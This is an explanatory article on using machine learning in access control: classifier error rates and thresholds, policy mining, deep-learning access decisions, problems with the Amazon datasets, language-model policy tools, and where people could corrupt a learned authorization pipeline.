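# Machine learning in access control and the attacks on its pipeline

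## What access control decides, and what a classifier does

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what in a shared system, such as a file server, a hospital records system or a payroll application. Each request has a subject, a resource and an operation. The subject is the user who makes the request; Krishnan's *Toward Machine Learning Based Access Control* counts running programs as users alongside people. The resource is what the subject wants to reach, such as a file, an application or a network. The operation is what the subject wants to do with it, such as read, edit or send. A policy defines which requests should succeed, and the access control system permits or denies each one.

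Authentication comes before that answer and establishes who is making the request, usually with a password, a fingerprint or a hardware key. Authorization is the decision about whether that requester may perform the operation on the resource. A nurse who signs in with the right password is authenticated, but she may not be authorized to open the file of a patient on another ward.

Authorization gets complicated because different people need different parts of the same record, so a single yes or no for each person is not enough. In a draft guide, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a patient who submits a health insurance claim. The claims examiner needs billing and diagnostic codes and a few demographic details. The patient's doctor has to check the diagnosis and the referral but does not need payment or address information. The patient wants to see the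 claim's progress, and the employer needs only the number of claims.

### Four access control models

The most direct way to write a policy is an access control list, which states what each user may do with a resource. The list for a folder called projectA might hold the entry "Alice: read, write". If Bob has no entry, he cannot access the folder. A list for one folder is easy to check, but the work becomes laborious when there are ten thousand folders.

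In role-based access control, people get permissions through their roles. An administrator gives Alice the role of accountant, and separately gives accountants the right to edit the budget. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the access decision as a cross-reference between these two sets of assignments. The system looks up Alice's roles, then checks whether any of them has the permission.

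Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces fixed roles with written rules about attributes, which are any recorded properties of the user, the resource or the situation. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins cardiology gets this access once her staff profile has the correct entries, without anyone editing the rule or the records. Rules can also compare the user's attributes with the resource's. Nobi and colleagues use a rule that lets a user read a resource if the user's title is "student", the resource's type is "document" and both belong to the same department. Under this rule, a computer science student can read a computer science document but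 not a physics document.

Relationship-based access control bases decisions on how the subject is connected to the resource, often through another person. *ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of test policies, includes a healthcare policy that covers authorized agents such as a patient's spouse. The spouse's access depends on two links, from the spouse to the patient and from the patient to the record, and not on the spouse's job or department.

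These models overlap. Hu and colleagues treat a role as one predefined kind of attribute, and researchers have written some of the ABAC Lab case studies as both attribute-based and relationship-based policies.

### One request from start to finish

Most larger systems split access control between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to permit or deny a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the resource, enforces that decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the messages between them and includes an example of the whole exchange.

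Alice, who has already signed in, tries to read account 123. The application that holds the account acts as the enforcement point. It pauses the request and sends the decision point a message with a subject (the user alice@example.com), an action (can_read), a resource (account 123) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The message may carry other attributes, such as Alice's department, network address or device identifier. Many decision points keep no records of their own and depend on the enforcement point for every attribute the policy mentions, so a wrong attribute in the message can lead to a wrong decision even when the policy is correct.

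The decision point evaluates the policy and returns true or false. If it returns false, the enforcement point must block the request. The decision also defaults to false if the evaluation ends in an error, so a fault locks Alice out but does not let strangers into the account. A refusal can include instructions for trying again. In another example from the standard, the decision point returns false and lists the stronger proof of identity it requires, including a second factor and a hardware key. Authorization here depends on how strongly Alice has authenticated. Her proof of identity was enough to sign in but not to perform this operation, and she can try again with stronger proof.

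Gazitt and colleagues do not specify how the decision point reaches its answer. It may evaluate written rules or run a trained model that makes the decision. In either case, the enforcement point would receive true or false.

### Why written policies drift

A written policy is, at best, correct on the day somebody checks it, and it has to be updated as the organization changes. Nobi and colleagues describe two results familiar to administrators. Some users have access they shouldn't, because granting access broadly saves administrative work, while others were blocked from access they should have when somebody tightened security.

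Suppose Alice moves from sales to human resources. Under access control lists, an administrator has to find every list that names her. Under role-based control, the administrator has to add her new role and remove the old one. Alice will ask for the new role if it is missing, since she cannot work without it, but she has little reason to report that she can still open the sales invoices, so the surplus permission can remain for years. Attribute-based control handles the move better, because correcting her department field changes every decision that depends on it. But someone still has to correct the field, and the rules can also become outdated, as when a rule names a department that the company then splits in two.

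*Machine Learning in Access Control*, a survey of the field, describes companies that reconfigure applications and deploy services so often that keeping roles matched to privileges becomes difficult and costly. Attributes need maintenance too, since people design many of them. Nobi and colleagues give the example of a customer's "platinum" status, which somebody has to derive from the customer's joining date, spending history and credit history before any rule can use it.

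So the permissions in force are not quite the policy that the organization intends. Existing permissions are the most convenient examples for a machine learning model to learn from, but a model that copies them faithfully will also copy their errors, both surplus permissions and missing ones.

### How a classifier turns records into decisions

A classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into classes, instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. In access control, the classes are permit and deny.

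The inputs to a classifier are its features, and the correct answer attached to each example is its label. In access control, an example is usually an authorization tuple, which records a user's attributes, a resource's attributes and the operations permitted or denied. Nobi and colleagues show one for user 1011 and resource 2021. Its features are eight numbers that describe the user and eight that describe the resource. Its labels are the four digits 1 1 0 1, which mean that the user may perform the first, second and fourth operations on the resource but not the third. The feature numbers stand for categories, so department 30 is not "more" than department 5. To keep the model from treating them as quantities, Nobi and colleagues encode most of them as rows of zeros with a single 1 that marks the category.

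The model starts training with arbitrary internal settings and gives each example a score between 0 and 1, higher for permit. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label, and the training program repeatedly changes the settings a little to reduce the loss. Nobi and colleagues use a standard loss, binary cross-entropy. For a score *s*, it equals −ln(*s*) if the label is permit and −ln(1 − *s*) if the label is deny. A score of 0.91 therefore gives a loss of about 0.09 if the request is labelled permit and about 2.4 if it is labelled deny. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they have the strongest influence on the settings.

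A model could do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so Nobi and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset and test on the remaining 20%. The ability to handle unseen requests is also much of the method's appeal. An access control list has no entry for a new user, but a classifier produces a score for any combination of features. That includes combinations no administrator considered, although the score may not be reliable.

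The last step compares the score *s* with a threshold *t*, permitting the request if *s* ≥ *t* and denying it otherwise. In an example from Krishnan, the model scores four operations by Alice on projectA at 0.91, 0.79, 0.21 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, Alice may perform the first two. With the same model, a threshold of 0.8 would allow only the first, and a threshold of 0.4 would allow the first, second and fourth.

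### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A classifier with a threshold can go wrong in two ways. A false permit grants access that the intended policy forbids. A false denial refuses access that the intended policy allows. The false permit rate is the number of false permits divided by the number of forbidden requests, and the false denial rate is the number of false denials divided by the number of allowed ones. (Nobi and colleagues treat a grant as the "positive" result, so what they call the false positive rate is the false permit rate.)

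A false permit harms the owner of the resource and the people whose data it contains, such as an employee whose payslip a stranger can now read. They are usually not present when it happens and may never find out. A false denial harms the user who made the request and anyone waiting for that user's work. It tends to be noticed quickly because somebody complains, but it can still be the more serious error, for example when a doctor cannot open a record in an emergency.

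Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't reflect this difference. It can also be high when a classifier fails completely, as E-Document shows. E-Document, a policy in ABAC Lab, is for a service that distributes invoices, payslips and other documents for several organizations. Bui and colleagues translated its 25 rules from a case study of a real company's requirements and used a program to generate the users and documents. With 500 users, 300 resources and four operations, 600,000 requests are possible. The policy permits 32,961 of them, or about 5.5%.

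A model that ignores its input and always denies is right on all 567,039 forbidden requests and wrong on all 32,961 allowed ones, so it is about 94.5% accurate and has no false permits. It is also useless, because nobody can open anything. An automatic procedure can end up denying everything without anyone intending it. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) had a program fill a list of up to 300 E-Document rules with those that matched the most records, and every rule it kept was a deny rule. They remark that such a result is easy to overlook in security, where refusing looks like caution.

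Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also trained a classifier on E-Document, as part of an audit of the fixed rules that surround learned decisions. The classifier combined many small decision trees and gave extra weight to the rare permit records. They deliberately made 15% of its training labels wrong. The table compares this classifier with the model that always denies. The error rates in the two lower rows come from their paper. The accuracy and the share of correct permits are calculated from those rates, assuming they hold across all 600,000 requests.

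| Setting | False permit rate | False denial rate | Accuracy | Share of permits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny everything | 0% | 100% | 94.5% | no permits |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 30% | 6% | 71% | 15% |
| Classifier, strict gate | 1% | 70% | 95% | 64% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier permits 94% of the requests it should permit, but it is far less accurate than a model that denies every request. Forbidden requests outnumber allowed ones by about seventeen to one, so permitting 30% of the forbidden requests produces some 170,000 false permits, compared with 31,000 correct ones. The bad labels cause some of these errors. With clean labels, the published figures imply a false permit rate of about 11% and a false denial rate of about 2%, which is much better but still less accurate than denying every request.

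The strict gate amounts to a higher threshold. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati used the classifier's scores on a separate set of forbidden requests to set the threshold so that only about one in a hundred would pass. False permits fell from 30% to 1%, and false denials rose from 6% to 70%. The strict setting has almost the same accuracy as the model that always denies, although the strict setting permits almost a third of legitimate requests.

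Models can also be biased towards granting access. Nobi and colleagues tested theirs on a public dataset of access decisions at Amazon in which about 93% of the records are grants. A model that permits everything would be about 93% accurate there, and their own models leaned towards granting, with a high false permit rate. Such percentages are little help in predicting how a model would behave in use unless the reader knows which requests they cover. The 5.5% in E-Document is a share of all *possible* requests, while the Amazon records come from decisions about access that employees actually had or sought, and people mostly ask for things they expect to get.

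The threshold for granting a request need not be 0.5. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati chose the threshold that best balanced performance on the two classes, which was 0.255 for a classifier trained in the ordinary way and 0.582 for one that gave extra weight to permit records. Neither value accounts for the harm an error does. If a false permit causes a loss of *P*, a false denial causes a loss of *D*, and the score *s* is the true probability that the policy allows the request, then granting has an expected loss of (1 − *s*)*P* and refusing has an expected loss of *sD*. Granting has the lower expected loss when *s* is greater than *P*/(*P* + *D*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal and 0.9 if the loss from a false permit is nine times as large. The organization that runs the system has to supply *P* and *D*. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had no such values, so they declined to name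 a best configuration for E-Document. The formula also fails if the scores are not true probabilities. Extra weight on permit records is one cause of this, because it pushes every score upwards.

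## Where learned models are used in access control

The E-Document classifier made the permit-or-deny decision itself, but researchers more often use models for supporting tasks. The 2025 edition of *Machine Learning in Access Control* covers work from 2006 to the end of 2024 and divides it by whether a model replaces the written policy. When a model only assists, the organization still controls access through roles or rules, and the model helps people write, test or maintain them. In machine-learning-based access control (MLBAC), the trained model is the policy. Of the 38 studies in the paper's taxonomy tables, 26 use models as assistants and 12 concern models that make access decisions.

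Two other arrangements can occur on either side of this division. In a hybrid system, written rules handle the requests they cover and a model handles the rest. In a risk-based system, the model produces a score and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. The arrangement determines who could notice a mistake before an unauthorized person gets the data.

### Rules that people review before use

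Policy mining derives written rules from access logs or existing permissions. An organization might use it to move from access control lists to attribute-based control without writing rules by hand for thousands of permissions. The miner takes the current permissions and the attributes of users and resources, and returns rules that grant roughly the same access. Role mining does the equivalent for role-based control, producing a set of roles, each with its permissions and the people who hold it.

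Zhongyuan Xu and Scott Stoller designed a miner that several later studies use for comparison. Suppose a university's records contain four permissions to read:

- Ana, a computer science student, may read the computer science notes.
- Ben, a computer science student, may read the same notes.
- Chen, a physics student, may read the physics notes.
- Dana, a physics professor, may read the physics exam.

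The miner picks one permission as a seed, say Ana's, and writes a narrow rule for it that lets computer science students read notes belonging to computer science. This rule also covers Ben. The miner then generalizes the rule by replacing the two department conditions with a requirement that the user and the resource share a department. The wider rule covers Chen as well. If the miner also dropped the condition that the resource must be notes, Chen could read the physics exam. The records contain no such permission, so the miner discards that version. Dana's permission still has no rule and becomes the next seed.

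Once the candidate rules cover every recorded permission, the miner merges and simplifies them where it can. It then builds the policy greedily, repeatedly choosing the rule that covers the most uncovered permissions until all are covered. The first choice here is the student rule, which covers three. The system denies any request that matches no rule.

The check against granting too much assumes that the records are complete, but a missing entry in a log may only mean that nobody requested access. If Ben had never opened the notes, a strict miner would reject the correct student rule because the rule grants Ben access that the log doesn't show. Xu and Stoller therefore relaxed the check in a version of their miner for logs. The gaps can be large. The longer 2022 edition of *Machine Learning in Access Control* reports that only about 7 to 10% of employees had requested access in two Amazon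 logs, and fewer than 1% of users in the log of a computer lab at ETH Zurich.

Rhapsody, a policy miner that Carlos Cotrini and colleagues published in 2018, is designed for sparse logs. It finds candidate rules that cover enough logged requests, removes those that are too permissive, and drops any rule that has a shorter equivalent. Cotrini proves in his thesis that Rhapsody returns exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct under his definitions. He also sees an advantage in mining logs rather than existing permissions, because the miner can leave out permissions that nobody uses, so the result can be tighter than the policy people wrote. However, it could also leave out a permission that a doctor needs only in a rare emergency.

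An administrator who reads mined rules before adopting them has the best chance of catching an error. This review is necessary because mined rules are approximations, and it is easier when the rules are few and short. If a rule reproduces someone's surplus access, it at least does so in words the administrator can read. Some miners also look for errors in the records themselves. The 2022 edition describes a role miner by Frank and colleagues (2008) that treats the recorded permissions as noisy observations and flags those that fit no sensible role. Frank and colleagues could check its findings against errors they had planted in synthetic data for 200 users. For a real organization's 5,000 users, nobody knew the true errors, so they judged how meaningful the roles were.

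The same model can be used with or without an administrator's review. Ni and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to assign permissions from new applications to existing roles, and estimated that at least 70% of the assignments could run automatically. For most roles, its false positive rate was at most 5% and its false negative rate at most 30%. When an assignment runs automatically, the administrator doesn't review it first and would learn of a mistake only afterwards.

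Other models extract rules from prose, such as requirements documents and internal regulations. A network by Alohaly and colleagues (2018) identifies the attributes in a policy sentence, such as the job and rank in "senior nurse". It reached an F1 score of 0.96 for attributes of users and 0.91 for attributes of resources. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct and recall *R* is the share of actual positives it finds. The test sentences were partly artificial because existing documents mentioned so few attributes that the researchers inserted some.

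Models can also check policies. *Machine Learning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Hu, 2021) trains a classifier on the rules themselves. If the classifier cannot reproduce every rule's outcome, two rules may conflict, and a person should review them. P-DIFF, a tool by Xiang and colleagues (2019), learns a decision tree from a stream of access logs and warns administrators when the pattern of permitted requests changes. In tests on logs from five real systems, it found 86 to 100% of policy changes, and 89% of its warnings were correct. Its errors can waste an administrator's time or leave a policy mistake uncorrected, but they don't make the policy worse.

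### A neural network in place of the policy

Nobi and colleagues proposed Deep Learning Based Access Control (DLBAC) in 2022. A deep neural network (a classifier built from many layers of adjustable settings) replaces the rules, and no one has to design attributes. Its inputs are metadata that the organization's applications already hold, such as joining dates, access times and network profiles. The network has one output for each operation, and the decision engine compares each output with a threshold of 0.5.

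Nobi and colleagues tested three versions, each with a network design borrowed from image recognition, on two Amazon datasets and eight synthetic ones. The synthetic datasets had between 4,500 and 6,000 users and between 10,964 and 32,557 authorization tuples. A program generated rules, then created users and resources to satisfy them. In six of the synthetic datasets, the rules used ten to thirteen properties of each user and resource, but the networks and the miners received only the first eight. The researchers withheld the rest to imitate an organization whose decisions depend partly on information missing from its databases.

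The mined rules wrongly denied many requests that were absent from the training data. Xu and Stoller's miner granted between 0 and 25% of the requests it should have granted, and Rhapsody granted between 20 and 85%. Both had very low false permit rates. On the balanced datasets, the DLBAC networks granted more than 95% of allowed requests, with a false permit rate below 5% in most cases. This is the main evidence that a network generalizes better than mined rules, and it is fairly strong for data of this kind.

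The experiment is weaker evidence against written policies in general. Xu and Stoller's miner is designed to reproduce known permissions, so new users are a hard test for it, and it produced no result on the largest dataset. Rhapsody's low false permit rate is partly due to the choice of settings, since Nobi and colleagues kept only policies with a rate below 5%. An administrator writing the rules by hand might also know the properties that the experiment hid.

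The neural networks had a smaller advantage over simpler classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, came within 0.03 to 0.09 of the networks' F1 score on the larger synthetic datasets. On the Amazon data, the networks had no clear advantage.

Even a false permit rate of 5% may be too high in use. The synthetic datasets contain at most about one in a thousand of the possible user-resource pairs, and the training and test records came from the same generator. If a network still had 5% rates of false permits and false denials across all 600,000 possible E-Document requests, it would grant about 31,000 requests correctly and 28,000 wrongly, because far more of the possible requests are forbidden than permitted.

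No one reviews such a network's decisions before they take effect. A false permit goes through unless a separate rule blocks it, and afterwards only an audit would find it. Later work has extended the design without changing this. Chhetri and colleagues (2024) added environmental conditions as inputs. Llamas and colleagues (2025) developed a way to remove particular records from a trained model without full retraining, which is one of several approaches to updating a model after a policy change.

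### What the explanations can tell an auditor

An auditor can read a rule to see why it granted a request. Nobi and colleagues tried two other ways to explain their network's decisions. The first, Integrated Gradients, scores each input's influence on a particular decision. When the network granted a user called Dave an operation on projectD, one of Dave's eight metadata values and one of the project's had the most influence. Averaging the scores over fifty granted requests gave a ranking of the inputs for the network as a whole.

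Nobi and colleagues then used the scores to change decisions. The network had refused Carol the same operation on projectC, but it granted the request when they replaced two of her metadata values with Dave's. They repeated this on 4,581 refused requests, replacing values, in order of influence, with values from one granted request. One replacement turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and two turned about a third. The share rose to more than half before falling below 40% at the sixth replacement. They present this as a tool for administrators to estimate the effect of a change. It also shows that access can depend on just one or two fields, which matters when deciding who may edit them.

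Their other method trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree learns from the network's probabilities instead of the original labels, and each path through it can be read as a rule. A tree with a maximum depth of eight produced a rule for Dave's access that required, among other conditions, his first metadata value to be between 31 and 63. Such a rule is readable but may not be informative, since a range of category codes means little unless neighbouring codes stand for similar things. The tree also only approximates the network, so an auditor may be reading a rule that the network doesn't follow.

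### Testing the Amazon results

*On the Quality of Classification Models for Inferring ABAC Policies* (Cappelletti, Valtolina and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of classifier and found that all were about 50% accurate on Amazon logs. Liu, Du and Wang (2021), also using Amazon data, reported 92.6% accuracy for EPDE-ML, a decision engine built on a random forest. Different proportions of grants and denials in the test data may explain much of the gap.

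Amazon released two datasets. The one on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, has 32,769 records, of which about 93% are grants. The one in the UCI repository covers many more permissions, but researchers usually keep only the few that employees requested most. Nobi and colleagues kept seven, and about 75% of the resulting records were denials. The table shows how a model that grants every request would score on each mix of grants and denials, calculated from these shares.

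| Test data | Share of grants | Accuracy of granting everything | F1 of granting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, original mixture | 93% | 93% | 0.96 |
| UCI, seven permissions | 25% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Balanced sample of either | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |

Cappelletti and colleagues used balanced Monte Carlo cross-validation, which repeats the experiment on many random splits with equal numbers of grants and denials. Granting every request is 50% accurate on such data. Their classifiers had therefore learned almost nothing that carried over to new requests. The 2022 edition attributes this to sparse and unbalanced data, but imbalance explains much less once the samples are balanced. Data preparation may also have contributed, because it removed columns with many distinct values. If it removed the resource identifier, which has about 7,500 values in the Kaggle data, the classifiers had to evaluate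 requests without the identity of the resource the employee wanted.

The same study found very high accuracy on a third log, in which the classes formed well-separated groups. Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that the best technique depends on how separable the data are. The third log records how incidents were handled, however, so it provides little evidence about permissions.

Liu and colleagues used the Kaggle data for EPDE-ML. The 2025 edition mentions preprocessing but doesn't give the share of grants in the test records. If they kept the original mixture, EPDE-ML's 92.6% accuracy is slightly worse than the accuracy from granting every request. A model could then reach 92.6% by permitting every forbidden request and making a few other mistakes, or by permitting no forbidden requests and refusing 8% of the allowed ones. If they balanced the test data, 92.6% would be a large improvement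 on the 50% from granting everything.

EPDE-ML's other headline figure, an AUC of 0.975, is more informative. AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct permits against false ones. It equals the chance that a model scores a random allowed request above a random forbidden one. It does not depend on the share of requests that are granted, and a model that gives every request the same score gets 0.5. The score means that EPDE-ML separated allowed from forbidden requests well on whatever records Liu and colleagues tested. The score could still be inflated if they copied the rare denials to balance the data before splitting it, because copies of one record would then appear in both the training and test sets.

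Nobi and colleagues ran EPDE-ML themselves and found a high false permit rate on the Kaggle data, similar to that of their own networks. Both results can be true, since a model may rank requests well and still have a poor threshold. Neither the 50% nor the 92.6% is a usable estimate of the accuracy of learned authorization. Mingshan You's 2022 thesis focuses on the rare class and presents a framework that boosts it during training. In the Kaggle data, the rare class is denials, which a secure system most needs to get right.

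### Why so much rests on two datasets

The 2025 taxonomy lists thirteen public datasets from real systems. Seven are policies, four of them in ordinary prose. Only three are access logs, and one is a trace of requests to Wikipedia. The newest of the thirteen dates from 2018. Eight of the surveyed studies use the Kaggle data, so a quirk in that dataset can affect much of the field.

The records describe each employee with eight properties but give only an identifier for the resource, so a model cannot learn that two resources are alike. Anonymization has also removed the meaning of the values. In the UCI data, some employees with identical attributes have different permissions, so no classifier that uses only those attributes can predict every permission correctly.

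Organizations have good reason to keep access records private, since a log of who can reach what is useful to an intruder. Researchers use synthetic data instead, which provide a known correct answer for every request but contain only the complications that someone thought to include. The public policies in ABAC Lab partly address this limitation, because researchers can derive the correct answer to any request from real rules, but the users and the pattern of requests may still be artificial.

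### Models that fill gaps or score risk

Polisma, a framework by Jabal and colleagues (2020), combines rules with classifiers. It mines associations between users and resources from past decisions, generalizes them using statistically significant attributes, and adds restrictions to keep the rules from becoming too broad. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier then classify the requests that match no rule. Polisma turns their answers into further rules, so an administrator can inspect what the classifiers contributed. In a hybrid that uses the classifier's answer directly, the rules protect only the requests they cover. Most policy miners cannot supply the rules for such a hybrid, as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati observe. The mined policies deny every request that no rule permits, which leaves none for a model to decide.

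Risk and trust models leave the final access decision to a rule. Srivastava and colleagues (2020) built a hospital prototype that estimates whether a requester is genuine from the time, location and frequency of requests and the sensitivity of the resource. A random forest worked best, but people who knew the hospital still had to set some parameters. Khilar and colleagues (2019) scored users of cloud services by their history, including bogus and forbidden requests.

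When a risk score is too high, the access rule can limit the harm by asking for a second factor, which delays a genuine doctor by a few seconds. It offers no such protection when the score is too low, because the intruder's request looks ordinary and triggers no further check. Some of these models learn how a particular person behaves, which makes them similar to the biometric models used in authentication.

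### Learning a policy from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to more reward over time. In access control, the situation is a request with its attributes, the actions are permit and deny, and the reward depends on whether the decision was right. The method is attractive because nobody has to assemble a large set of labelled decisions first.

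Outchakoucht and colleagues (2017) proposed this for networks of connected devices but did not evaluate it. Karimi and colleagues (2021) developed a version for smart homes, where logs are sparse and few decisions have labels. They sped up learning by using hierarchies of attribute values, so experience with one value can inform decisions about related ones. They tested it on synthetic data and the Kaggle data.

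An agent trained on records with known answers can receive a reward for every decision. In a working system, the rewards have to come from people, who report false denials far more readily than false permits. An agent that learned mainly from complaints could therefore become increasingly likely to grant access.

### Language models as writers and deciders

Large language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of it, can take either role. Using them to write policies continues the older work on extracting rules from prose. *Identification and Attribution of Access Roles* describes AccessFormer, a system by Jayasundara and colleagues (2024) in which a language model drafts policies from requirements documents and the drafts are refined using a security administrator's feedback.

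Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how reliably language models draft clauses that refuse requests unconditionally. They gave three models the prose of public policies, but not the formal rules. Of 109 clauses based on explicit restrictions, of the form "only X may do Y", 63 would have refused something that the policy allows. A human author did no better, with 16 faulty clauses out of 23.

These errors occur because a policy can put rules for the same document in different sections. One section may say that only the sender can read a document, while another lets an auditor read it too. A clause that copies the first sentence faithfully will lock out the auditor. Across all the faulty clauses, 97% of the wrongly refused requests were allowed by a rule other than the one the sentence stated. A reviewer who compares such a clause only with its sentence would approve it. To find the error, somebody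 has to check the clause against the whole policy, as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati did by testing every possible request.

Language models can make access decisions from instructions that are too loose for a conventional policy. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), people describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences, and a model decides which permissions their smartphone apps should have. The study collected 307 such statements and 14,682 decisions by users and models, and compared the decisions for agreement with common choices, personal preferences and safe behaviour. Its proposed design passes uncertain cases back to the user, who can then catch a mistake, provided the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Vague statements also lead to less accurate decisions, and the people who write them may not realize how vague they are.

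*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) studies a more conventional task, in which a model answers questions about a database under a role-based policy and should refuse unauthorized users. It compares instructions in the prompt, further training, and a two-step design that checks permission before a separate step writes the answer. The two-step design is closest to the usual split between decision and enforcement, since a refusal at the first step can stop the answer from being written.

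*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) attaches permission labels to information and to users, and trains the model to work out, as part of producing its answer, whether the user's labels suffice. The same model therefore holds the information and decides who may have it. If it wrongly grants access, the information is already in the reply, and only a filter on the output could stop it from reaching the user.

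*LLMAC* (2026) uses a language model to decide access requests and explain its decisions in ordinary language. These explanations are easier to read than scores for eight numbered inputs. But the model generates these explanations as text, so they may be plausible without giving the real reason for a decision. An auditor would still have to test an explanation by changing the request and seeing whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts.

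### Documented use in production

None of this work documents an organization that lets a trained model make the final permit or deny decision in production. The 2025 taxonomy lists tests of models that make access decisions on synthetic data, the Amazon logs and the incident log, but some entries have no evaluation or do not specify the data. The language-model studies propose methods or test models on prepared examples. Companies may run such systems without publishing anything about them, and models that only assist administrators would be even harder for outsiders to detect.

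Nobi and colleagues suggested running a neural network alongside role-based or attribute-based control rather than replacing the existing system immediately. The written policy would take precedence when the two disagreed. Alternatively, the network could run in the background and audit decisions the existing system has already made.

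## The learning pipeline and the people who might attack it

An organization that lets a trained model decide access has to protect more than a policy file. The model's decisions depend on the records it learned from, the program that trained it, the file that holds its settings and the attributes that arrive with each request. Different people can change each of these, and many have no formal role in access control.

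### One record from collection to retraining

The authorization tuple for user 1011 and resource 2021 illustrates where these people might attack. The user's eight attributes are 30, 49, 5, 26, 63, 129, 3 and 42. The resource's are 43, 49, 5, 16, 63, 108, 3 and 3, and the permissions are 1 1 0 1. Nobi and colleagues generated the record with a program and gave the numbers no meaning. If it belonged to a real company, the second number in each list could be a department, and the four operations could be read, edit, delete and share. User 1011 would then work in department 49, which owns the resource, and could read, edit and share it but not delete it.

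Collection turns data from the company's applications into sixteen values attached to a user and a resource. The HR system might supply user 1011's department and joining date, the file server the resource's type, and the network logs her usual access times. The people who maintain this metadata have had no reason to treat it as a security setting. HR staff can edit the department field, the resource's owner can edit its description, and user 1011 can change her own access times by working late.

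Labelling adds the four digits. In the synthetic data, the labels come from the generated rules, so they are correct by construction. A company with a complete set of correct rules would have little need for the model, so in practice the labels usually have to come from past decisions. The Kaggle data, for example, cover two years of access that people at Amazon granted or refused by hand.

Anyone who can approve a request or edit the records afterwards can therefore write a label. An ordinary employee can influence labels indirectly by asking for access and giving her manager a plausible reason. The other Amazon dataset includes a history file, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes as having five columns: the action (adding or removing access), the resource or group, the login of the person affected, and the dates of the request and the authorization. No column records who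 approved the change, so someone who found a run of bad labels in that file could not trace them to one careless or dishonest manager.

Encoding converts the sixteen numbers into rows of zeros and ones for the network and leaves the four labels unchanged. The identifiers 1011 and 2021 are left out because the network's only inputs are the attributes. Anybody else with the same eight values as user 1011 would therefore get the same permissions on this resource.

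The engineers who maintain the encoding program also maintain a table that gives each category a position in its row. The decision point must later use the same table. If somebody swapped the positions of departments 49 and 50 after training, the model would treat each department's staff as members of the other, even though neither the records nor the model had changed. A department created after training has no position, so the engineers must decide how the system handles its staff.

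The training program takes the encoded tuples and produces a file of numerical settings. Nobi and colleagues trained their networks on sixteen tuples at a time, for up to sixty passes through the data, and stopped early if five passes in a row brought no improvement. Their smallest synthetic dataset has about 8,800 training tuples, or some 550 groups of sixteen. In a dataset of that size, user 1011's tuple would directly affect only one group in each pass, so a single false record will often have little effect. The engineers who run the training program have much more influence, as do the people who maintain the software it uses, whom the company may never have met. Nobi and colleagues, for example, took the source code for their network designs from Keras, a public library for building neural networks.

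Validation takes the finished model and the test tuples, and produces error rates and a decision about whether to use the model. Whoever chooses the test records or sets the threshold can influence that decision. The test can also miss errors in the access history when the training and test tuples both come from it. If a manager wrongly approved access for fifty people, a random 80/20 split would put about forty of those approvals into training and ten into the test. The model would then score well on those ten by repeating the manager's mistake.

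Once deployed at the policy decision point, the model takes a request and outputs permit or deny. Suppose user 1011 tries to delete resource 2021. Nobi and colleagues' decision engine looks up the current attributes of both in internal databases, encodes them and runs the network on them. If the network learned the tuple correctly, the score for deleting is below the threshold and the engine denies the request.

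HR staff can also affect decisions at this stage, because a change to the department field takes effect at the next request. Changing user 1011's department before training can alter decisions about everyone who resembles her, while changing it afterwards alters only the decisions about her, at least until the company retrains the model. Anyone who can replace the model file or change the threshold can affect every decision at once. If the enforcement point supplies the attributes, anyone who controls its messages can affect any decision that depends on those attributes.

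The decision point then writes a log entry. If the entry contains only the user, the resource and the refusal, an auditor can't reconstruct the decision, because the user's department may have changed since. The auditor needs the sixteen values as they were at the time, along with the score, the threshold and the model version. Log administrators can edit or delete entries, and every user adds entries by making requests.

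Retraining produces the next model from the old tuples, the new log entries and any corrections. The company can train from scratch or fine-tune the existing model by adjusting its settings to fit the new records. Nobi and colleagues consider full retraining too demanding to be ideal, but warn that a fine-tuned network can lose what it learned earlier. EPDE-ML, the random-forest decision engine, makes decisions in one phase and updates the model with current policy information in another. Everyone who could influence an earlier stage can also influence retraining, and the person who decides which log entries count as correct may have more influence than any of them.

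### How decisions become labels

If the company treats its log as a record of correct decisions, the model's decisions become the training labels for the next model. Suppose the model wrongly lets user 1012, another member of department 49, delete resource 2021. Nobody complains, so the next training set contains a tuple in which user 1012 may perform the third operation, deletion, on that resource. The next model is then somewhat more likely to let other people in the department delete it.

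Corrections only partly fix the training data, because people report false denials much more often than false permits. In a hypothetical month with 9,000 allowed requests and 1,000 forbidden ones, a model that gets 5% of each wrong produces 450 false denials and 50 false permits. If users complain about 400 of the false denials and an audit finds five of the false permits, the new training data still contain 50 wrong denials and 45 wrong permits. The wrong labels affect 4.5% of the forbidden requests but only about 0.6% of the allowed ones. Any company that relies on complaints would have the same kind of imbalance, which pushes the next model towards granting access.

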